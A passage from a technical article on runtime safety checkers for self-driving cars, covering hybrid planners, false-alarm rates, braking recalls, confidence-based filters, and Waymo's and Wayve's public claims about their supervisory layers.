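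*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives details about arbitration that NVIDIA hasn't published. Its system divides the work the opposite way from DRIVE AV. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner with 15 proposals, does most of the ordinary driving, and a learned planner that turns random noise into candidate trajectories takes over in unusual scenes. Both planners work in the nuPlan simulator from lists of objects and a map, so this is not a test of an end-to-end policy.

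The same scoring function rates each planner's best trajectory as excellent, ordinary or poor. The arbiter then applies these rules:

- If one planner's trajectory is poor and the other's is not, the better one drives.
- If both are poor, the learned planner drives, because it may find a way out.
- If neither is poor, the arbiter uses a running weight for each planner, which rises after excellent scores and falls after lower ones.
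- After the rule-based planner has scored "excellent" for a set number of cycles in a row, it gets control back.

The second rule is the reverse of Huang's, which falls back to the simpler system in uncertain cases. Each rule suits its setting, because there is no benefit to a simulated car waiting forever behind a parked vehicle, while a real car with passengers can usually stop and let the driver decide.

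| Planner | Ordinary scenes (Val14) | Hard scenes (Test14-hard) | Rare situations (interPlan) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 75 | 42 |
| SAH-Drive | 90 | 83 | 64 |

The hybrid gained 22 points in rare situations but lost 2 in ordinary ones. Most of the gain came from scenes that required overtaking or driving around an obstruction. The overtaking score rose from 9 to 78. The learned planner was active 6.7% of the time in one ordinary junction scene and 43.3% of the time in one overtaking scene.

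In rare situations, the learned planner scored 62 alone, and adding the rule-based planner and the arbiter raised that by only 2 points. A difference that small means little in this test, since PDM-Closed scored 48 on scenes with jaywalking pedestrians in one of the paper's comparisons and 29 in another.

The choice of switching rule made a much larger difference, because a capable learned planner can add almost nothing if the arbiter rarely uses it. When Fan and colleagues switched only on long runs of good or bad scores, the system scored 43, barely above the 40 the rule-based planner scored alone in the same experiment. When they switched only on the current scores, the system scored 58.

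When the learned planner takes over, SAH-Drive blends its path $p_L$ with the rule-based path $p_R$, weighted by their scores $s_L$ and $s_R$:

$$p = \frac{e^{\alpha s_L}\,p_L + e^{\alpha s_R}\,p_R}{e^{\alpha s_L} + e^{\alpha s_R}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how strongly the higher-scoring path dominates. If the scores are close, the result is the average path that would clip the lorry. The overtaking results suggest this seldom happened in the test, probably because a plan that stays stuck scores much lower than one that gets past. A car would still need to check the blended path before driving it. It would also need faster software, because some planning cycles took about a second on a desktop computer, and a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres in that time.

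### A knowledge graph as the safety layer

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to NVIDIA's arrangement. An end-to-end network, TransFuser++, drives until a checker flags its path as too risky, and then a second planner takes over.

The checker stores objects, lanes and signals in a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relations between them. It applies ranked rules to these facts. By default, the car has right of way at a junction. It loses right of way if the light is red, or if an ambulance is less than 20 metres from the junction or is expected to enter it within ten seconds. A higher-ranked rule restores right of way if the car is already in the junction, so that it doesn't stop in the ambulance's path.

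These conclusions determine the shape of a risk map. Each road user adds a hill of risk centred on its position:

$$U = A\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{\Delta y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right)$$

Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are distances along and across the road user, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the hill's length and width. The height $A$ is 4 for a high-risk car and 7 for a high-risk pedestrian. A junction where the car lacks right of way adds another raised area. The checker simulates the car following the network's path. If the risk at any point exceeds 0.7, it switches to the second planner, which searches the same map for a low-risk path to the goal.

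Janssen and colleagues tested this in 160 simulated CARLA scenarios in which a car or an ambulance ran a red light and was likely to hit the self-driving car.

| Runs with a collision | TransFuser++ alone | With the safety layer | TransFuser v6 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit the other vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| Hit a tree or fence | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The headline reduction of 89% covers only the first row. With trees and fences included, collisions fell 75%, from 48 to 12. A newer network with no safety layer had 8 collisions.

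All seven new collisions happened at the same junction, where the other vehicle came from the front. The second planner swerved to avoid it, but this required sharper steering than the car could manage at that moment. If the checker had simulated this fallback path, as it did the network's path, it might have detected the problem and braked instead.

The test also gave the safety layer several advantages. The simulator supplied the true speeds and lanes of other vehicles and identified the ambulances, and the whole system ran slower than real time. Because every scenario contained a real danger, the test couldn't measure how often the layer would intervene needlessly in ordinary traffic.

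### When the classical stack becomes the limit

An arbiter that checks both trajectories against the classical stack's rules will reject any trajectory that breaks them, even when breaking them is correct. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, a learned policy may respond correctly to the gesture, but a classical stack without a rule for it will respond only to the light. Further training of the policy won't help in that scene, because the arbiter will keep rejecting the correct trajectory.

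The second stack can make the car less safe overall as the policy improves. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous mistake in one encounter in 10,000, the arbiter wrongly rejects one good trajectory in 1,000, and the classical replacement is dangerous one time in 100. Wrong rejections then add one dangerous trajectory per 100,000 encounters, which is acceptable if the arbiter catches most of the policy's ten mistakes. If the policy improves to one mistake in a million and nothing else changes, wrong rejections cause ten times as many dangerous trajectories as the policy would alone. The developer then has to improve the classical stack too, or let it intervene less often.

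Janssen and colleagues leave the same question open, because they added their safety layer only to the older network. Added to TransFuser v6, the layer might have prevented some of the 8 remaining collisions, or its swerves might have caused more collisions than it prevented.

Hogan thinks combining rules and learning is the right way to start, but doubts that it can keep up with purely learned systems. The test drives provide only limited evidence on this. On an earlier drive in San Jose, La Rocco found that the Mercedes-Benz system waited longer than necessary and passed up gaps it could have used. The classical stack may have overruled a bolder policy, or NVIDIA may have trained the policy to be cautious.

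## Testing whether a guardrail makes the car safer

A crash-free drive with the guardrail switched on is weak evidence for the guardrail, because the policy might have driven just as well without it. The developer has to compare two versions of the car that differ in nothing else:

1. Drive the same policy through the same simulated scenarios with and without the guardrail. These must be closed-loop tests, so that each intervention changes what happens next.
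2. Repeat the runs with deliberate errors in what the car perceives.
3. Install the guardrail in real cars with its output disconnected, and record when it would have acted.
4. Connect it, with safety drivers on board, and see whether the earlier results hold up on the road.

The developer then counts the collisions the guardrail prevented, the collisions it caused and the interventions nobody needed.

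### Comparing route by route

If the policy alone crashes on 40 of 1,000 routes and the guarded car crashes on 12, the guardrail may have prevented 28 crashes and caused none, or it may have prevented 35 and caused 7. Only comparing the results route by route can distinguish these cases. Simulators also vary from run to run, so some routes will change from a crash to a clean run by chance. Driving the unguarded policy over the same routes twice shows how many routes change this way.

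*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a detailed comparison of this kind. The researchers added a guardrail in stages to a frozen policy, SparseDriveV2, and tested it on the 200 Fail2Drive routes that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also used.

| Version | Routes completed cleanly | Collisions per route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a rule-based check and braking as the fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
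| With a better scene description for the check | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with true object positions from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule-based check cut collisions by nearly four fifths, but the car completed slightly fewer routes cleanly because it often stopped with no alternative plan. Recovery manoeuvres got it moving again but almost tripled the collisions. A developer who reported only clean completions would therefore choose a different version from one who reported only collisions.

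Part of the gain may come from extra pedestrian and obstacle detectors, which the researchers trained in the same simulator and didn't test separately. The experiment ran on simulated time, so the results don't include the effect of planning delays. Each planning step took about 0.6 seconds of real time on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 8 metres.

To find out whether an intervention was necessary, a developer can remove it and run the scenario again. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes this test for a policy that received three brief corrections in one hazardous scene. The researchers removed each correction in turn and kept the timing of the other two fixed. If either of two brake applications alone would have prevented a crash, removing them one at a time makes both look unnecessary, so the developer should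 also remove them together.

### Deliberate perception errors

Rare perception failures may never occur on ordinary test routes, so developers have to create them. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) altered the information passing from a simulated car's perception to its control software. They ran 8,695 normal crossings of a junction without traffic lights and 9,661 with injected errors.

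Missed objects, blind regions, delays and errors in an object's direction all raised the odds of a collision. Phantom objects did too, so an error that should make a car more cautious can still be harmful.

If an end-to-end policy has no object list to edit, the developer has to alter the camera images to hide the dark trailer from it. When the checker has a separate scene description, the developer can edit that description directly. Hiding the trailer only from the policy tests whether the guardrail can correct the policy's error. But if the policy and checker share an encoder, the policy is very unlikely to miss the trailer on the road when the checker detects it, so the developer has to hide the trailer from both.

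### 360 needless interventions

Silent running on real roads is the best way to measure false interventions, because the guardrail meets ordinary traffic and can't cause a crash. Suppose it checks the policy ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 100,000. In 1,000 hours it makes

$$10 \times 3{,}600 \times 1{,}000 = 36{,}000{,}000 \text{ checks}$$

and raises 360 false alarms. If one real hazard occurs in that time and the guardrail catches it, 360 of its 361 interventions, or 99.7%, are false. The guardrail is right in 99.999% of its checks, but real hazards are so rare that false alarms still swamp the genuine ones.

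For no more than one needless intervention per 1,000 hours, the false-alarm rate $p$ has to satisfy

$$p \le \frac{1}{36{,}000{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-8}$$

This is 360 times lower than the original rate, and half the interventions would still be false.

Researchers usually test driving monitors at false-alarm rates far too high for use on the road. *EvoEye* (2026), which tests monitors on Baidu's Apollo driving software, sets their thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. Those rates are fine for comparing monitors, but at 1%, a monitor that checked ten times a second would raise about 360 false alarms an hour.

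### Why alarms come in bursts

The calculation counts each alarm as a separate intervention, but in practice false alarms cluster. If a radar mistakes a sign gantry for a stopped lorry, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another at the next check. Bursts then last five checks on average, so the 360 alarms would make the car brake needlessly about 72 times.

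Clustering also makes it less effective to wait for three alarms in a row before braking. If errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would almost never occur, but 64% of these bursts last at least three checks, so about 46 needless brakings remain. Waiting also delays braking by 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h the car travels 2.8 metres in that time, more than the 1.2 metres it had to spare in the first pedestrian example.

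In *AutoAgent0*, a similar delay mattered for one of the simpler monitors in the comparison, which checked the policy's scores for uncertainty and acted only after three consecutive warnings. When a pedestrian stood in the lane, the monitor didn't produce three warnings in a row, so it didn't act, and the car hit the pedestrian.

Needless interventions also cluster by place and weather. One car may brake needlessly every morning at a gantry on its route, while another car never does. If a guardrail produces no needless interventions in 3,000 hours, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per 1,000 hours, but only for driving like the sample. Measuring this rate takes far less driving than proving a low crash rate, so developers have little excuse for collecting all the data on a few familiar roads.

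### What needless braking does in traffic

Automatic emergency braking has been in ordinary cars for years, and its record shows the effects of false interventions. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the recall filings and its own investigations.

In May 2026, Hyundai decided to recall 421,078 vehicles because their collision-avoidance software could brake earlier than drivers expected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) attributes this to "conservatively tuned" camera software. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of cars struck from behind, with four alleged injuries. The remedy was to change the system's activation timing.

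Heavy vehicles have a worse record. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes an investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks that may brake for objects that aren't there. Of 347 reports that may relate to the fault, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Trucks of the same models with another supplier's braking system had a significantly lower claim rate, so the choice of system probably matters, not just the roads or the drivers.

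NHTSA found that unwanted emergency braking may be related to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents in Honda's CR-V and Accord. Some owners alleged that the fault kept happening in the same car, as expected if such faults cluster. According to NHTSA, an investigation of two other Honda models, the Insight and Passport, began with 475 reports and three alleged crashes.

Some needless slowdowns are less dangerous. In June 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of "phantom braking" in 695,000 Teslas without requiring any action. Complaints covered about 25,900 cars, but NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) identifies no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which nobody would be there to do in a driverless car. These slowdowns came from cruise control and driver assistance, not the separate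 emergency-braking system.

These figures show that the harm from needless braking depends on how hard the vehicle brakes and what is behind it. They don't give the probability that needless braking causes a crash, because drivers are more likely to report a crash than a brief scare.

### Strict or permissive?

A stricter guardrail intervenes earlier and leaves wider margins. Suppose that, over 100,000 hours, a stricter setting prevents one more collision but also makes the car brake hard needlessly 100 more times. If one in 100 of those needless brakings leads to a rear-end collision, the change causes as many collisions as it prevents. It might still be worthwhile if it prevents collisions with pedestrians and causes only minor rear-end ones.

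The researchers behind *AutoAgent0* varied the score that a trajectory needs to pass their check, on 34 routes.

| Minimum score | Collisions | Timeouts | Routes completed cleanly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 29 |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 28 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 22 |

The strictest setting eliminated collisions, but the car ran out of time on more than a third of the routes. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard also reduced collisions but increased timeouts. The differences between the middle rows are probably noise, because collisions went from four to two to five as the setting barely changed. The test therefore supports a moderate setting, but not 0.43 in particular.

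Simpler guardrails did worse. In a separate comparison on 160 routes, the policy alone completed 63.8% cleanly. Adding a check based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety lowered this to 55.6%, and the uncertainty monitor lowered it to 46.3%.

### Strictness that follows the policy's confidence

In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, published in October 2026, Javier Borquez and Jaime Fisac of Princeton University tested the filter mentioned earlier, which becomes stricter when the policy is less confident. The platform was a simulator for F1TENTH, a racing series for small autonomous cars. A learned policy turned laser scans into steering and speed, and the filter changed its commands as little as necessary to satisfy

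$$h_{t+1} - h_t \ge -\gamma h_t$$

Here $h$ is the clearance to the track boundary if the car makes the best available emergency stop, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of that clearance the car may use up in one step. If the clearance is 2 metres, it can shrink in one step to 1.84 metres under a strict $\gamma$ of 0.08, or to 0.9 metres under a permissive $\gamma$ of 0.55.

A separate network measured confidence by how well it could reconstruct each scan, much as SelfOracle does with camera images. This confidence measure moved $\gamma$ between the two settings. The policy had trained on gentle left-hand corners, but the test tracks had sharp corners and right turns. Borquez and Fisac also reduced the tyre grip in half the tests without giving the filter this information. Each entry covers 60 laps.

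| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | no completed laps |
| Always strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted to confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjustable filter roughly matched the permissive filter's lap times with normal grip and, like the strict filter, had no crashes with low grip. Its practical advantage over the strict filter was small, since the strict filter was equally safe and at most 1.2 seconds a lap slower. Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary and say they need confirmation in broader simulations and on real robots.

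The result also depends on a coincidence. The confidence network can't detect grip, but its confidence fell at sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low grip mattered most at those corners. If a gentle corner like those in training were icy, the network's confidence would probably stay high, and the filter would stay permissive when it needed to be strict.

The dark trailer creates the same danger on a public road, so confidence should never relax the guardrail beyond a setting that would be safe if confidence were ignored. That limit doesn't help if the guardrail also misses the trailer.

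*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes an alternative that ignores the policy's confidence. The filter adjusts its switching threshold by comparing how safe it expected the next state to be with how safe that state turned out to be. This could reveal ice once the car slides more than predicted, but not a trailer that the filter hasn't detected, because the prediction would seem correct until it was too late.

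### Testing again after every update

An update can break a guardrail without changing any of its rules. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to a group of early-access drivers, and by the next morning they were reporting false collision warnings and emergency braking. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), two chips could stop communicating when the car woke from a standby mode. The camera networks then ran inconsistently and produced wrong velocities for nearby vehicles, which triggered the braking. Tesla switched off emergency braking on affected cars or restored older software, and sent out a fix on 25 October. It knew of no crashes among the 11,704 recalled cars.

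A new policy can cause problems even if the guardrail's inputs stay accurate, because it may drive closer to the limits and trigger more interventions. It may also have learned to work with a particular filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots keep the filter they trained with because their policies have learned to avoid its overrides. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a system that never left its safe region but still set off alarms until the researchers retrained the monitor's safety function.

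Improving the driving policy also lowers the base rate of situations that need intervention. Suppose a guardrail makes one genuine and one needless intervention per 1,000 hours. If a better policy makes genuine interventions ten times rarer and the needless rate stays the same, the genuine share falls from 50% to about 9%, even though the guardrail is no worse.

### Why replayed recordings mislead

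Replaying old drives through the new software takes few resources and will catch some false alarms, but the recorded car doesn't respond to the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail triggers braking at 7 m/s². One second later, a real car would be 3.5 metres further back than the recorded one and 25 km/h slower. The recorded car continues at its old speed, so the guardrail may raise alarms about a danger that braking would already have removed. The driver behind doesn't react to the braking in a replay, so it can't show whether braking would have caused a rear-end collision.

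Replay can also rank policies wrongly. Across seven policies, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* finds no significant link between distance from the recorded reference path and closed-loop driving score. The NAVSIM score predicted closed-loop performance much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. Even so, SafeDrive had the best collision score on replay and ranked third overall on replay, but fifth in closed loop. The study attributes this drop to excessive caution, which is doubtful because SafeDrive also made more progress on replay than two of the planners that overtook it in the closed-loop ranking.

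Closed-loop tests need checking too, because a benchmark's own controller could prevent the errors that a guardrail test is supposed to expose. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that the default controller in the Bench2Drive benchmark often replaces a policy's steering with its own. When they turned this override off on ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20, while the score of another policy, VAD, hardly changed.

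The benchmark's comfort score has a different flaw, which favours guardrails that stop the car too often. Across eight policies, the score correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still.

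## What Waymo, Wayve and GM disclose about their supervisory layers

Outsiders can't test a commercial car with and without its guardrail, so they have to judge the guardrail from what the company publishes. They need to know what inputs it uses, whether it is separate from the driving policy, whether it is learned, what it can do about a bad trajectory, and what evidence supports it. Of the three companies, Waymo answers these questions most fully, but it still leaves out most of what an engineer would ask first.

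### The layer in Waymo's cars

In a Waymo car, a learned policy proposes trajectories and a second onboard system checks each one. In August 2026, Waymo said this validation layer compares each trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo considers the layer essential for driverless operation at scale.

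A backstop can presumably veto a trajectory. Waymo doesn't specify what the car does after a veto, though on a freeway that choice matters almost as much as the veto itself. The car could follow another of the policy's candidate trajectories, stop in its lane or move to the roadside.

Waymo calls the layer "independent" in the August post and "separate" in its December 2025 post, but a separate program can still rely on the policy's perception. If the layer depends on the objects and validation signals that the policy's network produces, it shares that network's blind spots. If it processes the lidar and radar data itself, it is a guardian in the full sense. Waymo's cars have the sensors for this, but neither post describes such a design.

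Waymo also has a supervisor outside the car, an AI system called the Critic, which searches driving logs and simulations for bad driving. Waymo says that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". However, the Critic, the simulator and the driving software all derive from the same Waymo Foundation Model. If that model represents a kind of hazard poorly, the driving software could mishandle it on the road, the simulator could omit it from tests, and the Critic could miss the mistake.

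### Can a checker be AI and still be a backstop?

Waymo describes the validation layer as "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This is much more complex than the check in Sha's sorting program, which is a single pass through a list. Eight weeks before the August post, Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report, had described Waymo's safeguards as a more conventional approach based on rules, software coding and maps.

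Both descriptions can be accurate if engineers write the limits and neural networks detect the conditions those limits depend on. A rule against entering a closed lane takes one line of code, but recognising a closed lane is much harder because a road crew may mark it with cones, an arrow board, a parked truck or a person waving a flag. Any checker that enforces this rule therefore needs some learned perception.

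A network that judges the trajectory itself is harder to justify, because the developer can't prove that it rejects every plan that breaks a limit and has to estimate its miss rate by testing. Those test results can become outdated after developers retrain the policy, because the checker was trained on the mistakes of earlier policies and the new one may make different mistakes. In the Simplex pattern, developers can retrain the policy without changing the verified checker. TOAD demonstrated how a learned checker can fail when its search found trajectories that a previously accurate scorer wrongly rated highly.

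A supervisory layer could keep most of the guarantee by using a fixed check to reject any trajectory that breaks a physical limit, and letting a learned part add rejections but not cancel them. If the learned part mistook a closed lane for an open one, the car would still have to leave enough distance to stop for any obstacle it detects. There would be more false interventions, since each part would add its own.

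If the learned part could also permit violations, the car could cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. But the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the network's decisions about when to make an exception. The phrase "hard backstop" suggests that Waymo allows no exceptions to at least some limits. Waymo hasn't said which ones, or whether they include traffic laws.

### What the crash record can show

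Waymo's best evidence is its crash record, which reflects the performance of the whole car. Waymo has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The injury figures come from that analysis, and the other two rows from results Waymo publishes alongside it. The last two columns are estimates calculated from Waymo's rounded percentages.

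| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Waymo, roughly | Human drivers, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 185 | 1,026 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | 78 | 435 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 3 | 58 |

With only about three serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% due to chance alone. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller reduction for a broader class of crash. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

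These numbers don't isolate the effect of the validation layer. The table would be the same whether the policy alone would have had 185 injury crashes and the layer prevented none, or the policy alone would have had 1,000 and the layer prevented 815. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. Waymo must have some internal comparison behind that statement, but Thirumalai gave no figures.

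The comparison may also leave out freeways, where Waymo had its most public failures of 2026. In an earlier version of the safety page, with data through December 2025, Waymo used human benchmarks for surface streets only. Quartz (2026) reports a related criticism from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

### Thirteen closures in spring, eleven in autumn

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. It happened five more times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the system failed to recognise construction zones, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

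A check limited to physics and collisions would probably have approved such trajectories. Suppose a car enters an empty closed lane at 65 mph, or 29 m/s, with the nearest worker 150 metres ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs 60 metres to stop, so it satisfies the braking rule for another 90 metres. The path is smooth, and a map made before the roadworks shows an open lane. To reject the plan, the checker has to detect the closure and have a rule about it.

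A car that recognises a construction zone can still act wrongly if the rule against entering it has the wrong priority. A car about to hit a stopped lorry should swerve through the cones if nobody is working behind them, so an absolute ban would sometimes cause a crash. Waymo's June update changed how the system ranks construction zones against other hazards. It also improved recognition and made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Slowing suits an uncertain detection because it does little harm if the detection is wrong. At 30 mph, the car in the example would need only about 13 metres to stop.

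Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. The department cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective action, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It was still working on a permanent fix when it announced the recall on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed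 Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

Neither the June fix nor the validation layer reliably kept cars out of closed lanes, as 11 more entries followed the first 13. These counts don't show whether the rate went up or down, because the fleet grew between spring and autumn and Waymo hasn't given its freeway mileage for the two periods. Waymo published its description of a "hard backstop" on 26 August, between the two sets of entries.

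### The bus that the car had already stopped for

School buses are a more direct test of a layer meant to check traffic laws. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stay stopped while a school bus has its stop signals on. From September 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes set off again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Because the cars were also designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses, the software in some cars wrongly determined that they were in the bus's way and should move.

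Unlike in the dark trailer case, the cars had detected the bus. A supervisory layer with a firm rule about stop arms could have used the same scene description to reject the plan to set off. Waymo's layer may have had no such rule, or it may have contained the same exception for priority vehicles. The company's filing doesn't mention the layer. Waymo updated the cars in November 2025, after 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

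NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation agency, describes how a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up students on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

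If the policy and the validation layer both accept a remote answer as fact, one person's mistake can defeat both, a common-cause failure. Waymo could let remote staff make the car more cautious but not overrule a traffic-law check. However, a car that mistook a parked, empty bus for an active one would then wait until the bus left.

US regulators opened a new review of Waymo's conduct around school buses in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had completed its fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, although the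 period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires somebody to report the car.

Two more 2026 recalls fit the same pattern. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads, a car may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. The other recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, but then temporarily lost sight of the officer because something blocked its view. A checker that judges each moment separately would lose the officer's instruction once the officer was hidden, so its scene description needs to retain earlier information.

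In most of these cases, the car failed to apply a rule whose meaning depended on the situation. Waymo told regulators that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing the school buses. The supervisory layer may therefore be good at preventing collisions but much worse at enforcing traffic laws, which would fit both the crash record and the recalls. Waymo could make this testable by publishing how often the layer rejects a trajectory, why, and what happens in simulation if the car follows the rejected trajectory.

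Waymo has a commercial reason to present such layers as essential. It has already paid for extra sensors, maps and years of validation, and rivals would have to match them if regulators adopted its standards. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo published the August post to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to self-driving.

### Wayve: safety inside the network

Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, licenses an end-to-end policy to carmakers. In Sequoia Capital's November 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, chief executive Alex Kendall said Wayve can't just add data "and hope that hallucinations go away". He said the architecture must be safe by design, meaning that it stays end-to-end but is functionally safe and supports a robust safety case for its behaviour.

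Functional safety usually covers faults in electronics and software, such as a failed chip. A safety case for behaviour has to show why the car won't drive into a trailer when every chip works. A runtime checker is one way to support that argument, but Kendall doesn't describe one. When asked about the industry, he said that people who want end-to-end AI "with hard constraints" often end up with a hybrid of rules and learning that combines the worst of both or adds cost and complexity.

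The closest thing to a checker that Wayve has publicly described is a "safety map". Claims Journal reports that Wayve's driving engine maps the traffic as it unfolds and identifies safe paths through it. The map works as a guardrail if the car discards any trajectory that leaves those paths, but it is an auxiliary output if it only helps the network plan. In either case, the policy's own engine produces the map, so the map probably misses the same hazards as the policy. Neither that report nor Kendall's interview describes a separate runtime checker, so Wayve's public case for safety rests mainly on the policy itself.

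Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, explains this choice by arguing that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in unforeseen situations, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next. Waymo's recalls offer some support, since it was often difficult to work out which rule applied. Kendall also describes Wayve's car slowing in London fog and edging forward at a blind turn until it could see.

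In both of Kendall's examples, the car can detect that its view is limited, but it can't do so with the dark trailer. Caution learned from data and a check on physical limits address different failures, and Badrinarayanan's criticism of rules doesn't show that a car should do without the braking rule.

Kendall also rejects the demand that engineers be able to trace each decision to a single line of code. That position is reasonable for debugging a large network, and Kendall says good tools now exist for studying how such networks reason. But a customer such as Nissan still has to decide whether to put the system on sale. Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, calls Wayve's system the "most advanced" but finds it hard to see how the system makes decisions.

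A human driver still supervises much of what Wayve demonstrates. In December 2025, the engineering consultant Dickmann rode in one of its development cars near Stuttgart, a drive described in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (2025). The car had cameras on all sides, a forward radar that Wayve was phasing in, and no lidar. It handled icy streets, narrow turns and pedestrians smoothly, but it was a Level 2 system, so the driver remained responsible. A single morning's drive without heavy rain, snow or low sun can't establish a failure rate. Dickmann expects the hardest questions about end-to-end systems to concern safety cases and European approval, and left them for a later interview.

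Nissan signed a production agreement with Wayve in December 2025 and plans to use the system in its Elgrand people carrier in Japan during the year ending March 2028. In June 2026, Wayve announced that it would also supply robotaxis built by Stellantis for Uber's network. Its London service with Uber had not yet started, but Uber expected the city's first robotaxis within months. A driverless service would have no supervising driver, so whether and how Wayve checks its system at runtime will matter much more there than in a supervised Nissan.

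Wayve's position suits its business as well. The company has raised $2.8 billion on the promise that one network can move between countries, carmakers and sensor sets without new maps or local code. That promise would be worth less if each move required engineers to write and validate new driving rules. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop and deploy but wouldn't call either approach safer.

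### GM: why a guardrail isn't enough

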